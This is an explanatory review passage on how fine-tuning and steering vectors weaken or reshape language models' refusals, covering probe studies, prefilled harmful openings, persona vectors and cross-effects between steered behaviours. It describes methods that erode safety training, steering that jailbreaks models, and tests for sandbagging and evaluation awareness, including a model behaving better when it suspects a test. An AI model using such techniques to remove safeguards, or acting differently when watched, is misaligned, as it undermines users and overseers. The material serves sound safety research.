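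Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did on the same data. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance was 54–84% after full fine-tuning and 34–59% after LoRA. However, full fine-tuning also changed the model more. Cao and colleagues measured how far each request's activations moved, in units of the original distance between the average harmful and average harmless request. At the end of the request, Llama's activations shifted by 1.0 to 1.5 units after full fine-tuning and 0.6 to 0.7 after LoRA. They did not check whether the two methods learned the new data equally well, so LoRA's advantage may again partly reflect less learning.

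Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviours other than refusal. Cao and colleagues applied the LoRA recipe to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. After training on general instructions paired with direct answers, it almost stopped reasoning. At most 50 of its 676 answers contained a completed chain of thought. The researchers left this model out of their main results because its answers before and after training were too different to compare.

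### Erased or disconnected

A model may comply more often because it has lost the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or because it still represents that distinction but refuses less. Cao and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart with probes, simple classifiers that they fitted to the models' activations.

They ran each original model on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and recorded its activations after every layer. For each layer, they fitted a probe that scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models' activations on new requests. This tests whether the distinction between harmful and harmless requests still lies in the same direction as in the original model. A newly fitted probe could find the distinction even if fine-tuning had moved it to a different direction.

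They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed marker that follows the request and opens the model's turn. The second position is closer to the decision to refuse, because the model computes the first token of its answer there.

One measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The original models' probes were already close to 1, so Cao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

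separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

retention = separation in the fine-tuned model / separation in the original model

If the mean scores were originally 10 pooled standard deviations apart and are now 4 apart, retention is 0.4, even though the probe may still rank almost every pair correctly. The median results were:

| Probe | End of request: refusals weakened | End of request: refusals held | Before answer: refusals weakened | Before answer: refusals held |
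|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, refitted | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Request length, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

When applied at the end of the request, the frozen probe worked as well as it had on the original models. Its AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. It is therefore unlikely that refusals weakened because the models lost the ability to recognize harmful requests.

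Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, which had not changed. The scores are scaled so that 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Llama originally refused a request to rob a bank, which scored 1.02. After training on Alpaca, the score fell to 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After training on GSM8K, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused. Across models whose refusals had weakened, the median score was 0.39 for harmful requests they complied with and 0.62 for those they refused. The original probe's threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests just before the answer, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

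Refitting the probe recovered some of the lost separation, raising it from 0.38 to 0.67. Part of the loss therefore came from the information being rearranged, and the rest came from the two groups becoming less linearly separable.

Fine-tuning might disturb anything encoded just before the answer, since every training example changes how the model begins its answers. Cao and colleagues controlled for this with a probe for something unrelated to harm, whether a request was longer than the median for its group. The length probe's retention also fell at this position, to 0.72 where refusals held and 0.58 where they weakened, so some of the loss is a general effect of fine-tuning. But harmfulness was preserved better than length where refusals held, and worse where they weakened. Within each of the eight models, harmfulness retention was lower in every run that weakened refusals than in any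 run that did not. Length retention separated the two groups of runs completely in only two models.

The activations also changed early, before most of the rise in harmful compliance. In the LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusals, median retention before the answer was 0.50 after 25 steps, already close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This timing fits the idea that the change in activations weakens refusals, but a common cause of both could produce the same order of events.

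### Why a surviving signal may not help

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, not that the model uses it. For example, the length probe worked well on the original models, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 before the answer, but that is no reason to think these models decide whether to refuse based on length. To show that the harmfulness signal affects refusals, a researcher would have to change it and see whether refusals change too. Cao and colleagues did not do this, and they make no causal claim about either position.

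The signal at the end of the request is also weak evidence that safety training survived. Cao and colleagues cite work which found that models distinguish harmful from harmless requests before safety training. Safety training may mainly teach the model to act on that distinction. If so, fine-tuning could undo most of what safety training added without affecting the probe at the end of the request.

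The near-perfect scores also partly reflect the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so a probe could tell them apart by style. On requests from other sources, the original models' probes had an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.96 at the end of the request, and retention after weakening was 0.84. The distinction still survived much better at the end of the request than before the answer, where retention was 0.46, but it was not fully intact.

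The probe just before the answer may be measuring something closer to the tendency to refuse. In the original models, it flagged 47–83% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, many of which such models wrongly refuse. The probe at the end of the request flagged 1–6% of them. If the later probe largely measures the tendency to refuse, its scores would be expected to fall when refusals do, and the result would show where the change occurs but not why.

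*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives another example of information that is present in a model but hard to find, in this case whether the model's answer is harmful. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a model's answers. Linear classifiers separated harmful from harmless text much better at those tokens than at the ordinary words of the answer, and the separation improved as the answers grew longer.

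### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Cao and colleagues' results fit an earlier account of why refusals are fragile. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so once it has written "I cannot", it will probably go on to refuse. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the opening.

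Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much this opening mattered, Qi and colleagues started the answers of the base model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and in 57.0% when they supplied forty tokens. On harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

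An account like this predicts that protecting the first few tokens during fine-tuning should protect refusals, and Qi and colleagues tested it with a modified training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training answers. Their objective multiplies the training signal for the token at position t by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(βD))

where D is how much the fine-tuned model has raised the token's log-probability above the original model's, and β sets how strictly to limit the change. At the start of training D is 0 and w is 1, so the signal is the ordinary one. As D grows, w shrinks. If D has reached 2, w is about 0.04 with β = 2 but still 0.90 with β = 0.1. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn the new task freely except in its opening words.

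The harmless datasets were dialogue summaries, database queries and GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, 15.4% and 3.3% respectively. With the constraint, the rates were 3.2%, 3.2% and 2.0%. The model learned the first two tasks almost as well, but its GSM8K accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint could make little difference to Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data never took its attack success rate above 2.9%. The Llama result is stronger causal evidence than a probe could give, because Qi and colleagues intervened on the opening tokens and refusals improved.

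The account also fits where Cao and colleagues found the change, since the model computes its first answer token there. But it does not explain why some data weaken refusals so much more than others. Neither Alpaca's answers nor GSM8K's answers to arithmetic problems begin with refusals, yet seven of Cao and colleagues' eight models kept their refusals after training on GSM8K. The activations before the answer moved substantially even in those seven models. Something about general instructions must shift the activations in a direction that matters for refusal.

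Training can make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. Attack success after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the model lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of an answer, averaged over three models. Results from one model may therefore not carry over to another whose safety training was different.

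### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer an explanation of which harmless data weaken refusals. Fine-tuning a model on helpful answers to harmless requests that it wrongly refuses trains it to replace refusal with compliance, just as harmful fine-tuning does. The model might learn a narrow exception for that kind of request, or it might learn a more general tendency not to refuse and carry it over to requests that really are harmful. Wang and colleagues call the second outcome safety offset learning.

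They tested the idea by fine-tuning models with LoRA on harmless prompts that the models had originally tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. In one experiment they made four versions of a dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same 100 answers but prompts that the model was increasingly likely to refuse. They then had another model grade its answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help):

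| Prompts refused before fine-tuning | Average harm score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The original model's score was 1.01. Since the answers were identical, the increase must come from the prompts. In another experiment, the model initially refused more than 90% of the prompts in each of two datasets, but only one dataset contained a superficial cue that set its prompts apart. After fine-tuning, attack success was 5% with the cue and 69% without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage spreads when the model has many refusals to unlearn and cannot fit the data by learning an exception. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

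If the damage comes from learning to answer instead of refuse, then fine-tuning on the same prompts paired with refusals should leave harmful compliance low. Testing this prediction would help separate this account from rival explanations. Wang and colleagues ran this control twice, and attack success was 0% both times. But when the training answer was always the same refusal, the model gave that refusal to every harmless request too. With 154 different refusals, it turned down 66.5% of harmless requests, compared with 3.0% before fine-tuning. Because over-refusal was so severe, the 0% results cannot confirm the prediction, and Wang and colleagues report the question as unresolved. They did not run the remaining control, pairing refusals with prompts that the model was originally willing to answer.

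It is also unclear how much of the damage from *ordinary* data this account explains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 3.0% of the everyday instructions that Wang and colleagues held out for testing. At that rate, the 1,600 training examples in one of Cao and colleagues' runs would include about 48 that the model initially refused. That could conceivably be enough to cause the damage. In 2023, Qi and colleagues broke most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, but those were openly harmful and made up all of the training data.

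The two groups' results even differ on whether Alpaca does much damage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and its harm score on the AdvBench requests was only 1.13. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, and it complied with 34–59% of harmful requests, most of which came from AdvBench. Wang and colleagues used half the learning rate, half the rank, adapters on fewer matrices and a different scoring method, and any of these could contribute to the gap. The learning rate is a plausible cause because Qi and colleagues found that a higher rate and smaller batches generally made the damage from Alpaca worse. Whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the data.

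### When the later training is itself meant as alignment

None of these datasets was meant to improve a model's behaviour. Alignment edits often train on refusals, so they should be less likely to reduce refusals overall. They can still change which requests a model refuses, and two studies from 2026 show that an edit can improve one kind of refusal while making other behaviour worse.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, taught models to decline two kinds of question. The knowledge training covered questions that a model cannot answer, such as questions about fictional people. The safety training covered harmful requests, and also taught the models to answer harmless ones that look similar. Son and colleagues gave three chat models both kinds of training, in either order. They used full fine-tuning, not LoRA. All figures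 are percentages:

| Model | Training | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 62.9 | 65.5 | 26.4 |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 15.2 |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69.0 | 62.6 | 35.3 |
| | Knowledge, then safety | 70.5 | 70.1 | 18.2 |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 61.5 | 60.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 71.2 | 47.6 | 82.8 |
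| | Knowledge, then safety | 69.6 | 51.8 | 32.4 |
| | Safety, then knowledge | 60.3 | 45.3 | 84.2 |

The order of training made a large difference. When safety training came last, the models kept nearly all of their MMLU score and refused fewer harmless prompts than before. When knowledge training came last, all three lost capability, and Llama refused three-quarters of harmless prompts. A developer who checked only XSTest's unsafe prompts would have missed this difference, because each model refused the same share of them in either order (100% for Llama and Qwen, 93.5% for Gemma).

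Son and colleagues suggest that safety training first suppresses answering in general, and that knowledge training afterwards makes this worse. But knowledge training alone raised Llama's refusals of safe prompts from 26.4% to 59.6%, while safety training alone lowered them to 12.4%. A simpler explanation may be that whichever training came last had the greater influence, and that the knowledge training damaged what the safety training had taught the model about when not to refuse.

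Some of the apparent loss in capability was probably reluctance to answer. Llama scored 42.3% on GSM8K after knowledge training alone, but safety training then brought the score back to 66.6%, which training on refusals would be unlikely to do if the ability had been lost. Probes also suggest why the two objectives interfere. The change in activations between answering and refusing pointed in similar directions for knowledge and safety questions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the directions agreed most. Training one kind of refusal is therefore likely to affect the other.

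Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, provide a case that did use a cheap edit. They wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests in a supportive way, for instance by directing a suicidal user to a helpline. They trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-27B on about 7,000 prompts about self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Psychologically informed refusals, based on just 14 handwritten answers, served as the targets. These were the results without a system prompt, in percent:

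| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench: unsafe requests answered | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| XSTest: unsafe prompts refused | 59.0 | 17.0 |
| XSTest: safe prompts refused | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 80.2 |

The edited model answered none of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 categories, even in most reworded versions. But on XSTest it refused far fewer unsafe prompts than the original model did. It also lost about four points on MMLU, well beyond the sampling error of 0.3 points on each score. Limiting the edit to rank 1 therefore did not prevent these losses, although Barmina and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning on the same data, which might have caused larger ones.

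They suggest that the model learned to refuse within its five training topics and treated XSTest's unsafe prompts as outside them. That is hard to reconcile with its perfect refusal across SORRY-Bench's 44 categories. The two tests used different judges, and the XSTest judge may have failed to recognise the new supportive answers as refusals. Recorded refusals fell to 27% of their original level on safe prompts and 29% on unsafe ones. A judge that missed most refusals of this style would produce such similar drops, but so would a model that had become less willing to refuse anything on XSTest. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which happened.

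## The view that steering can change one trait and spare the rest

Fine-tuning on example answers gives a developer little control over what else a model learns from them. A steering vector should be more selective, because it acts along a single direction in the activations. If sycophancy has a direction of its own, a developer could weaken it without affecting mathematics, factual knowledge or refusals. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises research in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues made this case for what they call persona vectors. They used two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and focused on the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make up information).

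### Extracting a trait's vector

Panickssery and colleagues needed a set of multiple-choice questions for each behaviour, but Chen and colleagues needed only the trait's name and a short description. From these, their software generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, then records the model's activations as it responds. The persona vector is again the difference between two average activations, one over responses that show the trait and one over responses that do not.

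The team tested the vectors by adding them to the model's activations as it ran. The evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes later work that extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality trait, and combined them to control several traits at once. This suggests that the traits have at least partly separate directions.

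These tests show that a vector can produce its trait, but they don't show that it affects nothing else. Because the vector is computed by subtracting one group's average from the other's, it also includes anything else that tends to differ between the two groups of responses. For instance, a response that invents a fact also answers a question that a more careful response might decline, so a hallucination vector could include some general willingness to answer.

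### Why subtracting the vector can cost accuracy

To get models with bad traits to repair, Chen and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets that cause those traits. One contained mistaken answers to mathematics problems, and models trained on it gave evil, sycophantic and hallucinated responses to other questions. Subtracting the vector for a trait while a fine-tuned model ran reversed the personality change, but it could also lower the model's MMLU score.

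A likely reason is that subtraction acts on every token, whether or not the trait is present. Any activation h is the sum of some multiple of v and a remainder:

h = sv + remainder

h − αv = (s − α)v + remainder

Suppose s is 2 in a flattering answer. Subtracting with α = 2 brings it to 0 and removes the flattery. But if s is already 0 when the model answers a chemistry question, the same subtraction takes it to −2. The model may rarely have produced such a value in training, and its later layers may handle it badly.

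The damage should then grow with the strength of the steering. An older Anthropic study found this pattern when researchers steered along features, which are directions that represent particular concepts. They varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Capabilities held between −5 and 5 for every feature tested and degraded significantly outside that range.

More selective run-time edits should also do less damage, and two recent results fit that prediction. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed vectors for many characters, such as an editor and a jester, in models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and found a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from the rest. The researchers then capped activations along this direction, changing only those that strayed too far from the assistant's normal range. On jailbreak prompts, harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen3-32B and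 from 65% to 33% in Llama-3.3-70B. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence held steady or rose slightly. This is good evidence that a run-time edit can strengthen refusals with little loss of capability.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering only a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, still controlled the persona and produced much more coherent text than steering the whole residual stream did.

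### Adding the vector during training

Preventative steering adds the trait's vector during training and removes it before anyone uses the model, so it avoids the run-time shift. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine, because exposure to the trait during training makes the model more resistant to data that would otherwise instil it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the method limited the unwanted traits with little or no drop in MMLU scores.

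In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi tried the method on a more ordinary problem, teaching a model new facts. For a model, a true fact from after the training cutoff is much like an invented one, because the model has no prior basis for stating either. Training on new facts might therefore make it more likely to state other things it has no basis for.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 such facts, each rephrased as 20 short conversations, and then asked about every fact in new words. They also had another model score 200 answers to other questions for hallucination, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the facts but increased hallucination. Chen and Arditi then looked for the strength at which each kind of steering brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20:

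| Condition | Steering strength | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 93% |
| Vector subtracted while the model runs | 2.0 | 37% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79% |

Preventative steering and subtraction reduced hallucination by the same amount, so comparing them is fairer than most comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Preventative steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, and subtraction lowered it by 56. Subtraction also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while preventative steering preserved them at every strength tested.

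Subtracting the vector left the weights unchanged, so the 37% score does not mean that the facts were erased. The model would presumably have scored 93% again with the vector switched off. Subtraction probably suppressed recently learned facts along with fabrications. The 14 points lost under preventative steering are harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned those facts or may have learned them and become less likely to state them.

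Chen and Arditi also tested training data that would not have caused the trait anyway. They fine-tuned the same model on correct medical answers and, separately, on answers it had generated itself. Its MMLU score hardly changed. Evil was already near zero and stayed there, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero.

The training process may explain those falls. When a developer adds a sycophancy vector during training, it pushes the model towards flattery that the medical answers do not contain. Training can reduce the resulting error by counteracting the push, and the counteraction remains in the weights after the developer removes the vector. If so, preventative steering on clean data trains the model away from the target trait and anything else the vector encodes.

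### What happened to refusals

Chen and Arditi measured traits, new facts and MMLU, but not refusals. Tang and colleagues measured refusals in a later audit. They fine-tuned the same two models, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on data that induce either sycophancy or hallucination. During training they added the vector for the induced trait at strengths from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25.

MMLU stayed within 2.1 points in every sweep of strengths, and coherence did not fall. Attack success on HarmBench moved much further in some cases. All figures are percentages:

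| Training data and model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait expression, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hallucination:** Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| **Sycophancy:** Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

Most of the large shifts improved safety. On hallucination data, steering cut attack success by 39 to 85 points, and StrongREJECT scores improved as well.

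But fine-tuning on the hallucination data had already eroded the models' refusals. Without steering, Llama gave harmful answers to 61% of HarmBench requests after training on the hallucination data and to 8% after training on the sycophancy data, a gap that must be due to the data. Steering probably prevented much of the erosion, but there is no sign that it made the models safer than they were originally. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety tests on the original models, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the erosion steering prevented.

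The protection was also incomplete. HarmBench attack success approached zero in the two Qwen models, but the smaller one still complied with 25–30% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and the larger one with 37–43%. In Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at strength 2.25 and then rose again.

The hallucination vector increased refusals more than it reduced hallucination. Most of the safety gain appeared by strength 1.25, when trait expression was still above 96% in every model. A developer who tracked only hallucination and MMLU would have concluded that the vector had almost no effect.

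Overlap between the two behaviours could explain this. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) that run-time steering for various behaviours could raise or lower the success of jailbreaks. They attributed this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions that govern refusal. Son and colleagues had found that declining a question for lack of knowledge and declining it because it is harmful change the activations in similar directions. A vector that points from admitting ignorance towards inventing an answer may therefore also point from refusing towards complying. Adding that vector during training would then leave less of either shift for the weights to learn. Tang and colleagues did not measure the overlap, so this explanation is a conjecture about their models.

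Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and whether it appeared to make a model safer or less safe depended on the test. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while the StrongREJECT score (lower is safer) improved from 67% to 61% and the HarmBench score was unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT improved from 17% to 5% and HarmBench also improved, but XSTest compliance rose slightly. Llama did worse on HarmBench and slightly better on XSTest.

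Each point in the audit comes from a single training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Chance is unlikely to explain the drops on hallucination data, which are very large and appear in all three models, but it could easily explain some of the sycophancy results. Llama's improvement on XSTest, from 8.5% to about 6.5%, is a difference of four prompts. The 17-point rise in Qwen2.5-14B is 34 prompts and is harder to attribute to chance, although Cao and colleagues once saw harmful compliance vary by 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

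Even so, the audit supports the narrow conclusion that preserved capability is no evidence that refusals are unchanged. MMLU and coherence looked much the same when attack success fell by 68 points as when unsafe compliance rose by 17.

The audit is weaker evidence of how well preventative steering works at its best. Tang and colleagues added the vector at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer and brought hallucination back to its original level. For the 14B model, Tang and colleagues chose the layer by scaling up from the 7B model, without testing alternatives. Suppressing the trait more strongly might have different side effects.

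They also subtracted the vectors at run time, but from the original models, which showed the traits only 4–34% of the time beforehand. Trait expression fell below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% except when they suppressed hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%. These figures don't show which method is better, because the fine-tuned models had much stronger traits to suppress.

### Steering in Anthropic's own models

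Anthropic has published some evidence from its commercial models, though not a comparable audit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes tests of the model, reports that researchers used steering before release to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on biology tasks. They inhibited vectors for refusal or for evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that someone is testing it, and looked for a rise in accuracy. Accuracy stayed close to that of a control run, which gave no evidence of deliberate underperformance and also suggests that the steering did little harm to the model's biology skills.

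Inhibiting evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, according to a passage from the card that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Other evaluations showed limited effects. Anthropic considered two explanations. One is that the model simply behaves better when it suspects a test, so steering revealed how it would act in ordinary use. The other is that suspicion is part of how the model recognises misuse, so steering weakened a real safeguard.

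The steering did not fully remove its target either. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the steering nearly eliminated the model's written remarks about being tested, but Anthropic's analysis of the activations still found frequent signs that the model recognised the test.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and put run-time edits into a public product, Claude Fable 5, to stop rival companies from using the model to develop frontier AI systems. According to the original system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguard would make the model less effective on such requests through methods such as rewritten prompts, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the family that includes LoRA). Anthropic intended to weaken only this capability, so any damage to others would be a side effect. It estimated that the safeguard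 would affect about 0.03% of traffic and expected "minimal behavioral impact" beyond its target, but the quoted passage includes no measurements to support that expectation.

Users would not have known when the safeguard was active. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and began openly passing flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

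Anthropic's revised card reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable's restrictions. The failures resembled "answer thrashing", which the Opus 4.6 card illustrates with a geometry problem in which the model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but kept writing 48. Anthropic tracked the problem as a possible welfare concern and found that the version it launched did not increase apparent distress. Its account of the episode does not identify which kind of edit caused the failures or give benchmark scores or refusal rates for the launched version.

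## The view that steering one behaviour changes many others

Tang and colleagues' audit covered only two traits and three safety tests. To learn how common side effects are in general, researchers have to steer many behaviours one at a time and score all the others each time. Ong and colleagues did this in August 2026 for 67 behaviours in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). The behaviours include giving examples, asking clarifying questions, writing secure code, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. They applied the vectors while the models generated responses, rather than during training as in preventative steering.

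### Scoring every behaviour against every other

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair brings out the behaviour and the other suppresses it. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed the score for its own behaviour, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

With each vector, the model answered each of 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths. The prompts came from six varied sets, including ambiguous requests, coding problems, messages from upset customers and borderline-harmful questions, because a behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear. Strong steering garbles text, so the researchers first found the widest range of strengths at which the answers stayed coherent. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale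 from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores s at their strengths α:

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied by the width of the range of strengths, which gives the change in score from one end of the range to the other. Suppose that steering for empathy raises the score for asking clarifying questions steadily from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.4 at the highest. The cross-effect of empathy on clarifying questions is then 0.4. The range runs from negative to positive strengths, so a developer who only strengthens a behaviour should expect about half the reported change.

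Ong and colleagues counted a cross-effect as real if variation between prompts was unlikely to explain it, after correcting for the thousands of pairs they tested. By that standard, steering one behaviour changed the other in 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen. The median real effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but a few were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative (its tendency to volunteer unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied widely between vectors. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

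These effects are unlikely to be noise. The design could typically detect cross-effects as small as 0.10 to 0.12 points, about half the size of the median real one. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, although the researchers tried this in just a handful of cases. When they rebuilt the matrix of cross-effects separately from each half of the prompts, the two rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.86.

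The scores are less certain. A second judge model from another family ranked a subset of the answers almost identically to the first, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one researcher rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement met the standard the researchers had set in advance for only four. The matrix is therefore strong evidence that steering changes many things a language model can detect, but weaker evidence that a person would notice all of them.

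### One pattern behind most of the changes

In all three models, a single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Each vector has one number for how elaborate it makes the answers, each behaviour has one for how much its score rises with elaboration, and the product of the two is the predicted cross-effect. The vectors range from ones that make a model answer briefly and stop to ones that make it take initiative, give examples and build up its explanations in stages.

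The pattern doesn't seem to come from overlap among the judge's 67 categories, because on unsteered answers the strongest pattern in the scores explained only 9–10% of the variance. It also doesn't seem to come from the judge giving longer answers higher scores. When Ong and colleagues removed the statistical effect of length from the scores, the pattern still explained 71–76% of the variance.

Much of the headline result therefore reflects one fairly mild side effect. Steering makes answers fuller or terser, which few developers would call damage. But about half of the individual cross-effects came mainly from something else. This was especially true of effects on the core safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, so keeping answers equally elaborate would not prevent those effects.

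Public benchmarks, many of which need no judge model, also show widespread side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models with two to eight billion parameters. They steered to reduce hallucination, to reduce social bias and, as a test of robustness, to suppress refusal. They then measured the effects on 18 datasets covering nine areas. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

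entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

taken over the datasets outside the target area. Squaring stops improvements on one test from cancelling losses on another. If steering raises one score by 6 points and lowers another by 8, the average change is −1 but the entanglement is about 7.

Reasoning scores hardly moved, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, changed most, and one score worsened by as much as 76%. Moral judgement and political views also shifted. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's stated political views to the left and Llama's to the right, so a developer could not assume that a side effect in one model would appear in another. Steering Llama-3.1-8B not to contradict or go beyond a supplied text also partly jailbroke it, even when Siu and colleagues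 applied the vector only to prompts that seemed to call for it.

Some of these results are weak evidence about ordinary use, because many of the broadest changes came from suppressing refusal, which no developer would do to make a model safer. The hallucination and bias results are more relevant to alignment, but in those the methods often had only a weak effect on the behaviours they targeted.

### Effects that run in opposite directions

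A natural way to predict side effects is to compare steering vectors, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If the vectors for two behaviours are similar, steering one should strengthen the other.

Ong and colleagues found many pairs of behaviours for which this reasoning must fail. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This is plausibly because thorough answers include caveats, whereas answers focused on uncertainty may be incomplete. Among pairs in which both effects were real, 18–26% had opposite signs. These signs were reproducible, with both matching across random halves of the prompts in at least 95% of such pairs.

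No symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair. Cosine similarity gives the same number whichever vector comes first:

cos(v_A, v_B) = cos(v_B, v_A)

Any measure of how alike two vectors are gives the same prediction for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. When the true effects are +0.3 and −0.3, one of the two predictions has the wrong sign.

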